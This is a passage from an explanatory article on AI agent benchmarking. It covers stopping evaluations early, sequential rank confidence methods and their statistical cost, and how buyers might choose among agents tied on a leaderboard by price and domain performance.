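EarlyEval instead shortens the trials. Shi, Sun and colleagues trained a program on the logs of earlier agents to predict whether a trial will succeed, and the program stops the trial once the prediction is confident enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved 26% of the steps and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.991, and three of the 16 agents moved by one place. The average error is harmless when agents are 10 points apart, but it is larger than most gaps between agents ranked next to each other.

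Evaluators can also stop a comparison early, once the answer is clear. Checking ordinary confidence intervals after every few tasks and stopping when they look decisive is a mistake, because each check adds to the chance of a false conclusion. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times during the test. With methods designed for a single check at the 5% level, 30% to 51% of the simulations produced at least one false statement.

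Their own method allows any number of checks as results come in. It measures the evidence that A is better than B by the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fixed share of the current total on A at each task. If A isn't better, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The method averages over several bet sizes and then corrects for testing every pair of agents in both directions.

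This freedom reduces statistical power. A calculation from Khosravi and Huo's formula, using their standard bets, shows that their method needs 13 tasks that only A passes, and none that only B passes, to establish a difference when the tasks are a sample from a larger population. A single McNemar test needs six. Khosravi and Huo find that the loss of power is small when the evaluator checks the results only once, halfway through or later.

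Stopping an evaluation early saves the most testing when one agent is far better than the other. Comparing models that perform similarly may take almost the whole benchmark, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes in a survey of these methods.

### Buyers who want one winner

A buyer who has to choose one of ten agents tied in success rate on a leaderboard can decide by price, speed or performance in one domain. The agents often differ much more in these respects than in success rate. Dong and colleagues compared four agents with known prices from the tied top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that the median cost of a trial ranged from $0.44 to $2.47.

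In the invented example, A costs $1.30 more per trial than B and solves 1.6 more tasks in every hundred, so each extra success costs about $81. Even if A's true lead is 7.3 points, the top of the interval, an extra success costs about $18. A buyer who values a completed task at $10 should choose B, even without knowing which agent is more capable. If a failure would cost thousands of dollars, A is the more sensible choice, although its lead is uncertain. If the work is mostly customer support, B scores higher and costs less.

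A leaderboard could name a winner by combining quality and price into a single score. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, and varied how much quality counted relative to cost. When they changed this exchange rate from 0.5 to 2, 129 of the 137 neighbouring pairs swapped places. Such a ranking has a clear winner, but which agent wins depends largely on the exchange rate. Buyers with a different exchange rate are better off with the tied group and a list of prices.
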